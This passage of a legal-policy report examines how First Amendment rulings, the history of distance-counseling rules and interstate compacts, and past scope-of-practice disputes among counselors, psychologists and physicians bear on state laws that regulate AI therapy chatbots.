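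Colorado has already rewritten its law. The new version, HB26-1322, forbids therapists to impose any predetermined outcome on a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, according to *Conversion Therapy*, published by CLEAR, an association of regulators. Because the law now bars therapists from pushing in either direction, it at least looks like the kind Kagan described.

### Viewpoint, content and permission

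A law that forbade counselors to encourage divorce but let them encourage reconciliation would discriminate by viewpoint, and courts would almost certainly strike it down, even if the legislature meant only to prevent bad advice.

A state could forbid unlicensed people to counsel anyone about divorce, whether they favor it or oppose it. That law would be content-based, because a regulator would have to know what a conversation was about to enforce it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, and few survive it.

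The legislature could instead require a license for anyone who takes on clients in order to treat them, whatever they talk about. If a court accepts that this rule doesn't depend on the content of speech, it applies intermediate scrutiny. States often pass this test, which requires them to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

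Most practice acts for therapists resemble the third law, but their opponents say they are examples of the second. Colorado's definition of psychotherapy, for example, depends on a planned professional relationship and a therapeutic purpose, which supports the state's position. But a board would often have to learn what was said to judge the purpose. Federal courts have split on this question.

### Brokamp and the New Jersey doctors

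Brokamp began seeing clients in New York and the District during the Covid-19 pandemic, when both had relaxed their rules for therapists licensed elsewhere. As the relaxed rules expired, she needed a license in each place, because licensing generally depends on where the client is. NASW notes that the District's rule applied even if the counselor never left Virginia. Brokamp sued both governments.

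Brokamp lost her challenge to New York's counseling license in 2023. The Second Circuit held that the license requirement was content neutral because it applied to talk with certain therapeutic purposes in a professional setting, whether counselor and client discussed work, hobbies or films. It then upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny. According to Midpage's online case summary, *Brokamp v. James*, she had standing to challenge only the provision for counselors already licensed elsewhere, so the ruling did not test New York's requirements for new counselors.

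In *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held on June 24 that the license requirement violated the First Amendment as applied to Brokamp. Judge Timothy Kelly had signaled this result in an earlier order that described counseling as "speech, not conduct", excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *First Amendment Challenge to D.C. Licensing Requirement for Professional Counselors*. The Institute for Justice (2026) announced that the court had "struck down" the District's law. That wording suggests a broader ruling, but the decision applied only to one experienced counselor whom another state had already examined. By late November the case was before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District, according to the magazine Reason.

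The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, took a different approach on August 31, 2026, when it upheld the state's requirement that doctors hold a New Jersey license before treating patients there by video (Hardiman, 2026, *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*). One of the doctors who sued, Shannon MacDonald, is a cancer specialist in Massachusetts. A former patient with a rare childhood cancer now lives in New Jersey, and his family wanted to consult her by video if a yearly scan showed something new.

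The Institute for Justice would agree with the first half of the court's opinion. The court held that a doctor's advice is speech and that requiring a license for it regulates speech. It also held that New Jersey's rule depends on content, because giving a diagnosis without a license is what breaks the law. It distinguished New York's counseling license, reasoning that a counselor may talk about anything.

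The court then declined to apply strict scrutiny, because medical licensing has a long history and the rule did not favor any viewpoint. In 1518 Henry VIII gave London's College of Physicians power to license doctors. Physicians at the time mostly observed, speculated and prescribed, and left manual work to others, so licensing them meant licensing talk. Nearly all American states required a medical license by the 1830s. Most repealed their laws soon afterwards, but by 1898 every state had one again. The court found that the rule would pass even intermediate scrutiny, because the burden was slight. By the plaintiffs' own account, an out-of-state doctor could get a license for $550 in about three months, or for $700 within weeks through an interstate compact.

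The history is much less helpful to boards that license counselors. Psychiatrists are physicians and fall within the tradition, but states began licensing counselors in 1976, about four and a half centuries after Henry VIII's charter. Defenders of the boards can reply that doctors treated mental conditions long before then, and that New Jersey's definition of medicine includes such treatment. On that account, a counseling license lets more people do part of a job that once belonged to doctors. Opponents can point out that *Chiles* required courts to look for specific traditions and rejected a general one of regulating substandard care. The Third Circuit did not decide how far the tradition extends, because nobody disputed that the doctors' advice was medicine.

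### How the AI laws would fare

None of these cases involved software. If a court treated a chatbot's replies as protected speech, it would apply different tests to the main types of AI law.

| Type of law | Example | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI therapy | Illinois | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | Uncertain |
| Ban on advertising | Colorado's ban on claims that AI provides psychotherapy | The test for commercial speech | Valid against misleading claims, weaker against claims the company can prove |
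| Disclosure duty | Utah's notice that the chatbot is AI | Lenient review of factual notices | Probably valid |
| Bar on claiming a license | California's AB 489 | Little protection for false commercial claims | Valid in nearly all cases |

Illinois's ban on AI therapy does not discriminate by viewpoint, since it forbids an AI therapist to encourage or discourage a divorce. It is harder to say whether the ban restricts speech based on its content. The act covers services that treat mental health, a category defined by purpose, but it also covers services that diagnose, and the Third Circuit would regard a diagnosis as a message. A court following the Second Circuit would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, while one following the Third Circuit would have to ask whether any tradition supports the ban.

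A court could still strike down Illinois's ban under intermediate scrutiny. The ban is a heavier burden than the New Jersey requirement, which MacDonald could meet with a fee and some paperwork, because no chatbot can qualify for a license. A company would also point to Utah, where the legislature adopted milder measures in the form of notices, privacy duties and an optional safety policy. It could add that Illinois lets clergy, peer supporters and general-purpose chatbots have similar conversations.

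Illinois has a good argument on competence, because no state has examined the typical therapy chatbot, whereas Virginia had examined Brokamp before she asked to work in the District. Illinois would still need evidence of danger, particularly under strict scrutiny. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children, finding that correlational studies were insufficient evidence of harm. News stories about harmful chatbots, which helped to prompt the Illinois act, would be weaker evidence still. Trials and safety tests could therefore decide the case.

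Limiting a ban to children might not save it either. According to the Notice & Comment blog, no justice in the *Chiles* majority gave particular weight to the fact that Colorado's law protected only minors. A chatbot law that favored no viewpoint would have a better chance of being upheld than Colorado's did, with or without an age limit.

The limits on clinicians are easier to defend. Colorado's live-participation rule regulates how therapists use a tool, not what they say to clients, and it applies the same way whatever the tool produces.

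Since 1980 the Supreme Court has allowed states to forbid advertising that is misleading or that promotes something illegal. A restriction on other advertising must directly advance a substantial state interest and go no further than necessary. Illinois's ban on advertising AI therapy would therefore lose its main support if a court struck down the state's ban on providing it.

Colorado has to justify its rule on what companies may claim by itself, because companies there may lawfully offer much the same conversation under another name. The state can argue that "this app provides psychotherapy" misleads people who expect a trained human, and that is persuasive today. But the law also forbids claims that a system's output is equivalent to a therapist's services, and a company with a large trial showing equal results could say that its claim was true. The Center for Individual Rights, a conservative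 law firm, is already making a related argument for human practitioners. Its *CIR Statement on Chiles v. Salazar* argues that Louisiana cannot give practitioners' competitors an advantage by banning accurate descriptions of the practitioners' services.

A notice that the user is talking to software is factual and beyond serious dispute, so it fits the first exception in *NIFLA*. In the same case, however, the Court also struck down a California rule that required pregnancy centers without a medical license to disclose that fact in their advertising. It did so partly because a two-word billboard might have had to carry a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. A short line at the start of a chat, or Rhode Island's reminder every three hours, would burden a company far less.

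Requiring a product to state that it is no substitute for clinical care is riskier, because the statement is partly a judgment about quality. Colorado reduces the risk by making the statement a condition of exemption for wellness tools.

States have their strongest legal case when they bar companies from claiming that an AI system is licensed. Fraud is one of the traditional exceptions to free-speech protection, and a company that sells conversations with a "licensed psychologist" who does not exist is deceiving people for money. Such a rule also does not restrict the conversation itself.

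A state's power to restrict professional titles is limited when nobody is selling care or nobody is fooled. In *Serafine*, the court protected an unlicensed person's use of the title "psychologist" in a political campaign. A novelist may write a psychiatrist into a story, and a company that runs companion chatbots will argue that its psychiatrist characters are fiction too. That defense looks weak if the character assures a distressed user that its credentials are real, and stronger if the user set up the scene as a game. Evidence of what residents actually believed would help the state's case.

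The Institute for Justice's argument also weakens the case for licensing AI systems or clearing them as medical devices before release. If a state may not require permission to talk, it arguably may not require approval for a program that only talks. The government's best reply is that it is reviewing a product sold to treat an illness, as it would review a pill. Gorsuch's opinion rejects the argument that a human counselor's talk is conduct because it is treatment, so this reply works only if a court sees a chatbot as more like a pill than a counselor.

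### Whose speech is it?

The *Chiles* opinion describes the right to speak as belonging to "every individual". A chatbot is not an individual in that sense and has no constitutional rights, so a company challenging an AI law must identify a person or organization whose rights the law restricts.

The company that offers a chatbot could claim free-speech protection for its replies, because corporations have free-speech rights. The claim is strong for a scripted app like Woebot's, because a law against offering the replies would restrict what the company's employees chose to say, much like a ban on a self-help book. With a generative chatbot, nobody at the company chooses each reply. The company can argue that its engineers act like editors when they choose the training data, the instructions and the topics the system refuses. But a court might find the comparison weaker because nobody at the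 company reads a reply before the user does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about platforms that let AI make decisions about content.

Makers of scripted products have a stronger constitutional claim than makers of generative products, because it is clearer that they are speaking. Scripted products are also easier to review, so a state has less reason to ban them.

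The First Amendment right could also belong to the user, because the amendment protects people's interest in receiving information. Someone in Illinois who wants a chatbot's help with panic attacks is a willing listener. A company could rely on its users' rights without proving that it wrote anything. This seems the most promising argument, because it depends less on who the author is. Jackson answered in *Chiles* that patients need information that meets the standard of care and cannot tell good treatment from bad by themselves. Eight justices were not persuaded, but Chiles's client was talking to a trained counselor, not a chatbot.

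Courts have barely begun to address these questions. In 2025, at an early stage of the *Garcia* case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech. If higher courts held that it was not, the distinctions between viewpoint, content and permission would matter little for bans on the service, and a state would need only a rational reason to impose one. Limits on advertising and compelled notices would still raise free-speech questions, because people at the company write the advertisements and would have to display the notices.

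### The D.C. Circuit's next decision

Of the pending cases, Brokamp's appeal in the D.C. Circuit could settle the most. It would probably be the first federal appeals ruling since *Chiles* on a license for talk therapy, and it raises the two questions that other courts have split on or not addressed: whether a counseling license requirement depends on the content of speech, and whether the history of medicine can justify licensing a young profession. A win for Brokamp would conflict with the Second Circuit's decision on nearly the same facts, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts. The renewed proceedings over Colorado's old conversion-therapy law will probably settle less, because that law favored one viewpoint and most licensing laws do not.

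AI companies would benefit most if Brokamp won on broad grounds. If the D.C. Circuit held that a state may not require a license for therapy by conversation, they could cite the ruling against any ban on AI therapy, except where a court justified the ban by something specific to software. A narrow ruling that the District had no good reason to examine a counselor whom Virginia had already examined would help therapists who practice across state lines but do almost nothing for chatbots.

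## How boards handled counseling by telephone and internet

Counselors had been working online for about 25 years when Brokamp went to court over video sessions. Distance counseling, in which a human professional works by telephone, text or video, was the last new technology licensing boards had to deal with before chatbots, so how they handled it is the best guide to how quickly they adapt. Private associations wrote the first rules, boards relied for years on laws meant for office visits, and the first interstate system for remote therapy did not open until 2020.

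### Professional codes came before board rules

The National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC) is a private body that certifies counselors but cannot grant or revoke a state license. In 1995 it appointed a task force to study online counseling. The task force found some sites run by counselors whose years of experience were all face to face, and others run by anonymous people or people with fraudulent credentials. Nobody knew whether not seeing the client affected the results, or whether counseling across a state border was legal. The task force also concluded that nobody could stop counselors from opening online practices, whatever their colleagues thought. NBCC (1997) therefore adopted voluntary standards for online counseling but made clear that it did not advocate the practice. In a later policy, NBCC described them as the first such standards in the mental-health professions.

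Most of the 13 rules replaced something that a counselor in an office could take for granted. Among other things, counselors had to:

- use code words, numbers or pictures to guard against impostors where identity was hard to check;
- verify the identity of a parent who consented to a child's counseling;
- tell clients about encryption and how long the counselor would keep records of sessions;
- find a counselor near the client who could be on call, and pass on local crisis numbers;
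- list on their websites the problems they considered unsuitable for online counseling.

In its 1997 standards for online counseling, the National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC) suggested that sexual abuse, violent relationships, eating disorders and disorders that distort a person's sense of reality might be unsuitable for treatment online, but it admitted that no conclusive research supported the list. The drafters expected technology to outpace the standards, so they asked reviewers to judge ethics cases by the systems in use at the time rather than those of 1997.

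Two years later the American Counseling Association (ACA) issued standards that relied more on the counselor's judgment. According to *E-Therapy* (Manhal-Baugus, 2001), counselors had to assess at intake whether online work suited the client, and refer them to other kinds of counseling if it did not. Clients had to accept the risk that someone else might read their messages. Counselors also had to confirm that state law allowed what they were doing, which left the hardest legal question to each counselor.

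Online counseling grew quickly after 1996. Manhal-Baugus reported that a search that year found 12 mental-health sites, and that a few years later more than 250 sites and 400 therapists offered online counseling. Most used email because video was still too expensive and unreliable.

Some practitioners could also try to avoid the licensing question by arguing that e-therapy was not psychotherapy. Manhal-Baugus defined e-therapy as mental-health services from a licensed professional, yet wrote that it did not count as psychotherapy because it did not presume to diagnose or treat disorders. Makers of wellness chatbots now make a similar argument. The argument was weak for human therapists, because a therapist who exchanged emails with a depressed client for months was doing what practice acts describe, even if the website called it something else.

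Psychologists took a simpler approach. The American Psychological Association's ethics committee issued a statement on services by telephone, teleconferencing and internet in 1997, which the training company CEUnits reprints as superseded. The association's *2002 Ethics Code* then applied the same rules to work in person, by post, by telephone and over the internet. This kind of rule stays relevant as technology changes, but it gives psychologists little help with practical questions, such as what to do when a client two states away stops answering.

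The professions made some attempt at common rules. Several of them met in May 1997 and produced a set of core principles, and NBCC and others then worked on interim "Core Standards" for all mental-health providers.

Professional codes bind only members of the profession. Grupe and Yamaura, in *Ethical Standards For Online Advice Giving*, found that most people giving advice online were not bound by the codes or were unaware of them. State regulators still relied on the codes. Alaska's licensing agency posted a revised version of NBCC's standards, *The Practice of Internet Counseling*, and the Kansas board that licenses counselors posted a later one. Using an existing code was a sensible way for a small board to save effort, though posting it did not mean the board enforced it.

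### Practice takes place where the client is

In 1997, NBCC told counselors that there was no definitive answer to whether online counseling happened in the counselor's location or the client's. The client's location became the prevailing answer. This follows from the purpose of a practice act, since a state licenses therapists to protect its residents.

The clearest test began in June 2005, when John McKay, a 19-year-old Stanford student, ordered generic Prozac from a website based outside the United States. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007), the site sent McKay's questionnaire to a company in Florida, which passed it to Christian Hageseth, a psychiatrist in Colorado. Hageseth wrote the prescription without communicating with McKay, and a pharmacy in Mississippi filled it. McKay died by suicide some weeks later.

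The Medical Board of California investigated and referred the case to the local district attorney, who charged Hageseth with the felony of practicing medicine without a California license. Hageseth, a psychiatrist, argued that the alleged crime had taken place entirely in Colorado. The court disagreed, relying on an 1872 criminal statute that covers offenses begun outside the state and completed within it. Hageseth knew that the drug would go to a California address, and California requires a license to prevent unqualified people from treating its residents. The prosecutors did not have to prove that the prescription had injured anyone. It made no difference that Hageseth had worked online, since the court had little doubt that it could hear the case if he had used letters or a fax machine.

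Hageseth later pleaded no contest and was sentenced nearly four years after the prescription. The Almanac's *Doctor sentenced for Internet prescription* (2009) reported a sentence of nine months in jail and three years' probation, and quoted a prosecutor who called the case "uncharted waters". American Medical News' *Doctor gets jail time for online, out-of-state prescribing* (2009) reported that it was probably the first such prosecution across state lines.

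California already had a statute on Internet prescribing, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The fines applied only to California residents, and for anyone else the statute only required a report to the person's home licensing authority. The older practice act therefore reached further than the Internet statute, which a legislature might consider before displacing a practice act with a narrow AI law.

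In *Hageseth*, the court decided only that the prosecution could go ahead, and the case concerned a drug rather than counseling. The court also conceded that online prescribers usually hide their names and locations, and that finding them is difficult and expensive. An AI company is much easier to find, and if it sold its chatbot nationwide, it would struggle to argue that it did not foresee customers in California. Its better defense would be that software does not practice a profession at all. That question did not arise in *Hageseth* because a psychiatrist had written the prescription.

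The client-location rule can force clients to stop therapy when they move to another state. In CommonWealth Beacon's *Massachusetts should join the 43 states that allow psychologists to provide telehealth*, psychologist Diana Westerberg describes this happening to people who move for work and to military families. Westerberg adds that some of these clients turn to unlicensed coaches and chatbots, which would mean the rule leaves them without the licensed care it was meant to ensure.

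### Joint guidance and interstate compacts

Therapists who wanted to keep treating clients who left the state could get licensed in one state at a time, which was slow and expensive. The paper *Ethical and Legal Implications in the Provision of Online Mental Health* recommended a federal law, with the American Psychological Association advising on its content. Congress has never passed a general law of this kind, and the states made their own arrangement.

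The first step was shared guidance. Gavazzi reported that a new task force brought together the American Psychological Association, the association of state psychology boards (ASPPB) and an insurance trust that covers psychologists. Its telepsychology guidelines came out in 2013, and the California Board of Psychology (2013) included them in its meeting papers that October. They define telepsychology as psychological services delivered through telecommunication technologies, including telephone, video, email, chat and text. That wording makes it hard to argue that online therapy isn't therapy. Barnett and Kolmes describe the aims of this kind of work as better services and access for people who could not otherwise get them. The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) gave distance counseling its own section.

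Boards first borrowed codes that others had written, then helped write guidelines. But allowing a psychologist to treat a client in another state required legislation.

An interstate compact is an agreement that every member state enacts as law in the same words. Once enough states have done so, a joint commission runs it. License holders can use their home-state license to apply to treat clients in other member states without repeating the exams and paperwork. They must follow the rules of the client's state, so a psychologist in Arizona who treats someone in Colorado has to stay within Colorado's scope of practice.

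Under the Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact (PSYPACT), a psychologist first gets a credential called an E.Passport from ASPPB and then applies to the PSYPACT commission for authority to practice remotely, according to the Maryland Psychological Association's *PSYPACT FAQs* (2026). A separate authorization covers short periods of in-person work. Applicants need a doctorate, an unrestricted license and a clean disciplinary record.

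The Counseling Compact does much the same for counselors. A Texas bill to join it defines the resulting "privilege to practice" as equivalent to a license. In a video quoted by Wyoming Public Media's *New compact allows out-of-state licensed counselors to practice in Wyoming* (2026), Lynn Linde of the ACA stressed that this privilege depends on the home-state license. The ACA likens the compact to a driver's license, although counselors, unlike drivers, must apply to a state before practicing there.

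| Compact | Text ready | First use | Members | Where members can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSYPACT (psychologists) | 2015 | July 2020 | 43 states and other jurisdictions, late 2025 | Across the membership |
| Counseling Compact | Late 2020 | September 30, 2025 | 38 states and the District of Columbia | Nine states, September 2026 |
| Social Work Licensure Compact | By May 2023 | None by September 2026 | 35 states | Nowhere yet |

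ASPPB approved the text of PSYPACT in 2015, and the compact reached the seven states it needed in 2019, according to SimplePractice (2023), a software company for therapists. But PSYPACT (2024) lists Arizona's participation as effective on July 1, 2020, more than four years after its legislature voted to join. The latest official count found is 43 members, in PSYPACT's autumn 2025 newsletter, with Montana the newest. That count includes the District of Columbia and the Northern Mariana Islands, so Westerberg's "43 states" slightly overstates the number of states.

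States could not use the Counseling Compact as soon as they joined it. When the Counseling Compact (2025) announced that Arizona and Minnesota would go first, 37 other states and territories still had to adopt rules, set fees, arrange FBI background checks and prepare their computer systems. *6 states grant cross-state counseling privileges* (Becker's Behavioral Health) counted six active states in June 2026, and *Tennessee will become ninth state* (Counseling Compact, 2026) put the total at nine from September 1. Wyoming passed its law in 2023 but could not use it until 2026, because the compact's database did not exist yet.

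Social workers have waited even longer for multistate licenses. Their compact took legal effect in April 2024, when seven states had enacted it, and its commission first met that September, according to NASW-Minnesota's *Social Work Interstate Licensure Compact Update* (2026). Triad (2026), a company that sells training and services to clinicians, found in September 2026 that no social worker had received a multistate license.

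Little evidence links these delays to professional self-interest. Westerberg knows of no opposition to PSYPACT in Massachusetts, where the legislature is considering the bill for the third time, and attributes the delay to competing priorities and inertia. Boards have sometimes fought remote competitors, as Teladoc's suit against the Texas Medical Board suggests, but most of the delay in the compacts seems to come from ordinary administration. Boards may therefore take years to act on AI even when they have no wish to obstruct it.

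### The pandemic waivers

In 2020 several states took weeks to let therapists such as Brokamp treat residents by video under a license from another state. Compacts had taken years to arrange similar permission. The federal health department also announced that it would not penalize clinicians who in good faith used ordinary video apps that did not meet its privacy rules.

States still required therapists to hold a license somewhere, and the professional codes stayed in force. The American Counseling Association told counselors to keep following its 2014 code even where governments had relaxed the rules. It said that if a client had to use a mobile phone because the internet connection was poor, the counselor should work through the ethical problem, consult colleagues and document the reasons.

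The waivers were temporary, and as they expired, therapists again needed a license in the client's state or authorization through an interstate compact. PSYPACT, which had opened mid-pandemic, grew from seven members in 2019 to 36 by 2023. Experience with video therapy seems likely to have persuaded some legislatures to join, though many would probably have joined anyway.

Trials that randomly assigned clients to video or office sessions have mostly found similar improvement, particularly with structured treatments for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They provide less evidence about people in crisis, whom many trials exclude, and people without a private room to talk in. On the whole, the evidence supports the decision by some states to make remote therapy easier.

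No published study seems to compare how often clients complain to boards about video therapy and office therapy. Boards would need to record the medium of every complaint and know how many sessions took place in each, and they do not normally count sessions. The waivers offered an unusual chance to make the comparison, because states relaxed and restored their rules at different times. A board that allows an AI system on a trial basis could avoid missing a similar chance by deciding beforehand what to count.

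### How long the rules took

NBCC's task force makes 1995 a reasonable starting date, although telephone counseling is older. The first private standards followed in 1997. Psychologists had a code that named the Internet by 2002, and *Hageseth* confirmed in 2007 that an old practice act applied to online work. Guidelines that the boards' own association helped to write came out in 2013. The first compact followed in 2020. Counselors got theirs in 2025, 30 years after the starting date, although their profession had moved first.

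Legislatures have reacted to AI much faster than boards reacted to counseling by telephone and internet. Nevada's ban took effect in July 2025, a little more than two and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If boards have to write the details, as Maine's now must, their earlier record is probably a better guide to how quickly rules will follow.

This matters most for proposals that depend on states acting together, such as a shared license for AI therapists. PSYPACT and the Counseling Compact each took about five years to get from a finished text to a first user. If states finished the text of an AI compact in 2027, at that pace it would be usable in 2032, and by then companies would have replaced the systems it covered many times over. States could go faster by sharing a testing body through contracts, without waiting for dozens of legislatures to pass identical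 bills. A rule that covers the service whatever the medium, as the 2002 ethics code does, would need fewer revisions than one that describes a particular kind of model.

### What carries over to AI

The problems that worried NBCC in 1997 have mostly returned with chatbots. Its rule on impostors covered both counselors and clients, because neither could see the other. Laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI tell clients what they are talking to, but confirming who the client is remains harder, particularly with children. Code words can show that the same person has come back, but not that the person is an adult. NBCC's rule that counselors verify the identity of the consenting parent would be a heavy burden for a free app. Still, a company that offers treatment to minors has no obvious excuse for doing less than a solo counselor did by email.

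Some of the consent rules are easy to apply to chatbots, since a company can tell users how it protects their messages, how long it stores them and who may read them. The ACA's intake rule is harder to apply because it required the counselor to decide whether online work suited each client, while most chatbots accept anyone who opens the app. The FDA's advisers similarly wanted a clinician to examine patients before prescribing a therapy chatbot.

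NBCC's voluntary 1997 standard was stricter about emergencies than most current AI laws. New York requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, while NBCC called for the name of a counselor in the client's region as well as the local crisis numbers. Distance counselors learned early that they could not send help without knowing where the client was. A company with a million users could not arrange a local contact for each one individually, but it could contract with a crisis provider in each state and, with consent, share a user's location.

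The client-location rule carries over best to AI systems. Illinois already applies its ban to any company that serves Illinois residents, and courts have been familiar with the idea for decades. Compacts carry over badly because they depend on one state accepting another's examination of a person, and no state has examined and licensed a therapy chatbot.

Distance counseling changed the medium but still relied on a licensed person. Hageseth had a Colorado license, and Brokamp had one from Virginia. Even at the height of the pandemic, states relaxed the rules on where a therapist had to be licensed but still required a license. All of these practitioners had training, and a board somewhere could discipline them. The trials of video therapy also tested treatment by a therapist, so a company cannot use them as evidence for a chatbot that has no therapist behind it.

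## How boards handled disputes over who may practice

Distance counselors already held licenses, so boards had to decide only where and how they could work. Boards face a harder choice when people they have not licensed start doing similar work. Established professions have usually warned that clients would be hurt, and have usually stood to lose business too. Disputes over who may counsel in Virginia, diagnose in Texas and prescribe drugs in several other states give some idea of how far to trust such warnings about AI.

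### John Weldon and the counselors' license

A 1965 report to the Virginia General Assembly described psychiatrists who believed that clinical psychologists were practicing medicine when they dealt with personality disorders. In 1966 the legislature gave psychologists their own board and barred unlicensed people from practicing psychology, but it required the new board to send the state's medical board recommendations about anyone who wanted a license in clinical psychology.

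Within a few years the psychology board was using its new power against counselors. It went to court to stop John Weldon, a guidance counselor with a private practice, from practicing psychology without a license. Many counselors could not get that license. By the mid-1970s, according to Gladding's *History of and Trends in Counseling*, state psychology boards had become restrictive, and some barred graduates of counseling programs in education departments from taking the exam.

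In 1972 a Virginia court ruled that guidance counseling was a separate profession from psychology. Bob Pate, who campaigned for a counselors' license, recalls in Counseling Today's *Counseling profession reaches the big 5-0* (2009) that a court case provided the opportunity. In 1976 Virginia became the first state to license counselors.

Theodore Remley, who lobbied for that law and later chaired Virginia's counseling board, described the campaign to Gray and Kozak (2016) in *Lifetime Achievement in Counseling Series*. Counselors had to persuade legislators that some of their own colleagues were incompetent enough to harm the public. They also argued that counseling was distinct from psychology. Once licensed, they returned to the legislature and argued that the two were quite similar, because they wanted insurers to pay them for diagnosing and treating mental disorders.

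Almost every state also licensed counselors who were already practicing, whether or not they met the new requirements. This compromise got bills passed, but it conflicted with the argument that untrained counselors were dangerous, because it licensed some of those same counselors.

Psychologists and social workers opposed bills to license counselors, arguing that counselors lacked the education. Remley, who was not a neutral observer, thinks they also wanted to keep competitors out of jobs and private practice. Counselors took 33 years to win licensure in every state. California was last, in 2009, after two failed bills and five years of talks that ended with the psychologists' association dropping its opposition.

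Later evidence did not support the warnings. In 2010 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the federal government on health, reported on whether counselors should treat military families without supervision. Bergman (2013), in *The Role of Government and Lobbying*, quotes its conclusion that no evidence distinguished counselors from other practitioners in their ability to work independently or provide good care. The institute also thought that training was deficient across all the health professions, so its conclusion was only modest praise for counselors.

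Virginia went further in 2024, when it added a license for "psychological practitioners" with master's degrees, who may diagnose and treat mental disorders. The state's psychology profession is now admitting people with the level of training it resisted about half a century ago, when it took Weldon to court.

### Texas physicians and the word "diagnosis"

In Texas, a board sided with the newcomers, marriage and family therapists, because they were its own license holders. The therapists' practice act allows "evaluation and remediation" of emotional and behavioral problems in the context of families, according to Midpage's *Texas State Board of Examiners v. Texas Medical Ass'n* (2017). In 1994 the board adopted a rule letting them provide "diagnostic assessment" based on psychiatry's standard manual of mental disorders, Courthouse News reported. The Texas Medical Association sued in 2008,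 arguing that the therapists' statute gave them no such power and that another statute reserved diagnosis for physicians.

The physicians won at trial and again in the Texas Court of Appeals (2014). In May 2016 the state supreme court refused to rehear the therapists' case. Psychotherapy Notes' *MFTs lose diagnosis fight at Texas Supreme Court* (2016) warned that the defeat could affect other master's-level professions around the country. The defeat mattered because insurers generally pay for the treatment of a diagnosed disorder, so a therapist who cannot diagnose may struggle to get paid.

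The court then changed its mind, took the case and, on February 24, 2017, ruled for the therapists. According to LAW.co's *Texas State Board of Examiners of Marriage and Family Therapists* (2017), the court held that evaluating a client's problems includes diagnostic assessment and that the medical practice act does not forbid therapists from doing this within their own field.

Therapists had worked under the rule for 14 years before the physicians sued, long enough to look for clients harmed by a wrong diagnosis. But the case depended on the wording of two statutes, so neither side had to prove that the rule had hurt or helped anyone.

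### Psychologists who prescribe

While psychologists were defending their field against counselors, some of them also wanted to prescribe drugs, as psychiatrists do. In 1995 the American Psychological Association endorsed prescribing authority for psychologists with suitable training. It argued mainly that this would improve access to treatment, since many areas have no psychiatrist and a psychologist already treating a depressed client could add a drug. Medical associations replied that a doctorate in psychology does not teach how a drug affects the heart, the liver or a pregnancy, and some psychologists agreed.

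New Mexico became the first state to let psychologists prescribe medication, in 2002. Louisiana followed in 2004, Illinois in 2014, Iowa in 2016, Idaho in 2017, Colorado in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Governors vetoed similar bills in Hawaii and, twice, in Oregon. The states that allow it set conditions. New Mexico requires at least 450 hours of classes, a practicum with at least 100 patients, and two years of supervised prescribing before a psychologist may prescribe independently. Illinois does not let psychologists prescribe to children, people over 65 or pregnant women. Louisiana later moved oversight of its prescribing psychologists from the psychology board to the medical board, even though the medical profession had opposed letting them prescribe.

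The safety evidence begins with a Defense Department program that trained ten psychologists to prescribe in the 1990s. Outside evaluators judged that all ten prescribed safely, but ten carefully chosen people in military clinics cannot reveal much about rare mistakes. In 2024, Phillip Hughes and colleagues reported that, in insurance claims from New Mexico and Louisiana, patients of prescribing psychologists had fewer adverse drug events than similar patients of psychiatrists. Sicker patients may go to psychiatrists for reasons that claims data do not capture, so this is weak evidence that psychologists are safer, but better evidence that they are not much worse. Harm on the scale that opponents predicted would probably have surfaced in New Mexico after two decades, but a small rise in rare drug reactions might not have.

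### The usual path of admission

Professions that become established in mental-health care tend to gain their powers in a similar order, starting with a protected title and ending with insurance payment. The National Employment Counseling Association's *The Professional, the Quest for Licensure and the Value of Certification* gives the dates of the early steps for California's social workers. The later steps are clearest for counselors.

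| Step | What the profession gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Only people who qualify may use the name | California began registering social workers in 1945 |
| Practice | Unlicensed people may not do the work | California created its clinical social work license in 1967 |
| Diagnosis | Members may identify a disorder themselves | By 2010, 36 states named diagnosis in counselors' scope of practice |
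| Independence | Members need no physician's referral or supervision | The Institute of Medicine recommended this in 2010 for counselors treating military families |
| Payment | Insurers and public programs pay members directly | Medicare began paying counselors in 2024 |

The steps often overlap, and a profession can wait years between them. California's counselors won their license in 2009 but could not bill the state's Medicaid program for specialty mental-health services until 2014. Until 2022, they also had to meet extra requirements to see couples and families, according to CALPCC, their state association. Medicare took even longer to include counselors and family therapists. Bergman counted more than 30 bills in Congress after 2001 that would have added them, but Congress did not pass one until late 2022.

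Other professions contested nearly every step, with psychologists guarding psychological testing and physicians guarding diagnosis. Hilliard and Johnson, who consider this kind of regulation necessary, write that a practice act lets a profession defend its territory from "takeover" by other practitioners.

Millions of people already use chatbots for emotional support, although no chatbot has a protected title, a scope of practice or insurance recognition as a therapist. Proposals to license AI would let systems start with permission to practice, with an examination in place of a degree. The companies would then have a reason to lobby for the right to diagnose and for insurance payment, as counselors did, and they would have far more money to do it.

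### Listing therapists without licensing them

Colorado and Vermont avoided some of these disputes by requiring people who practiced psychotherapy without a license to register with the state. Neither state required a graduate degree to register.

Therapists on these lists also have duties to clients. Colorado therapists, licensed or not, must tell new clients in writing about their degrees and credentials and explain how the state regulates them. The statement must also say that clients may seek a second opinion or stop therapy at any time, and that sexual contact with a therapist is never appropriate. Vermont likewise requires therapists on its roster to disclose their training and explain how to complain. A board in each state can act on complaints and, in serious cases, end a person's right to practice.

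A list of unlicensed therapists protects clients only after something has gone wrong. In 2000 Connell Watkins, an unlicensed Colorado therapist, and an associate wrapped ten-year-old Candace Newmaker in a sheet for a "rebirthing" session, and the girl suffocated. A jury convicted both of child abuse resulting in death. The legislature banned the technique in 2001 but left the list open for almost two more decades.

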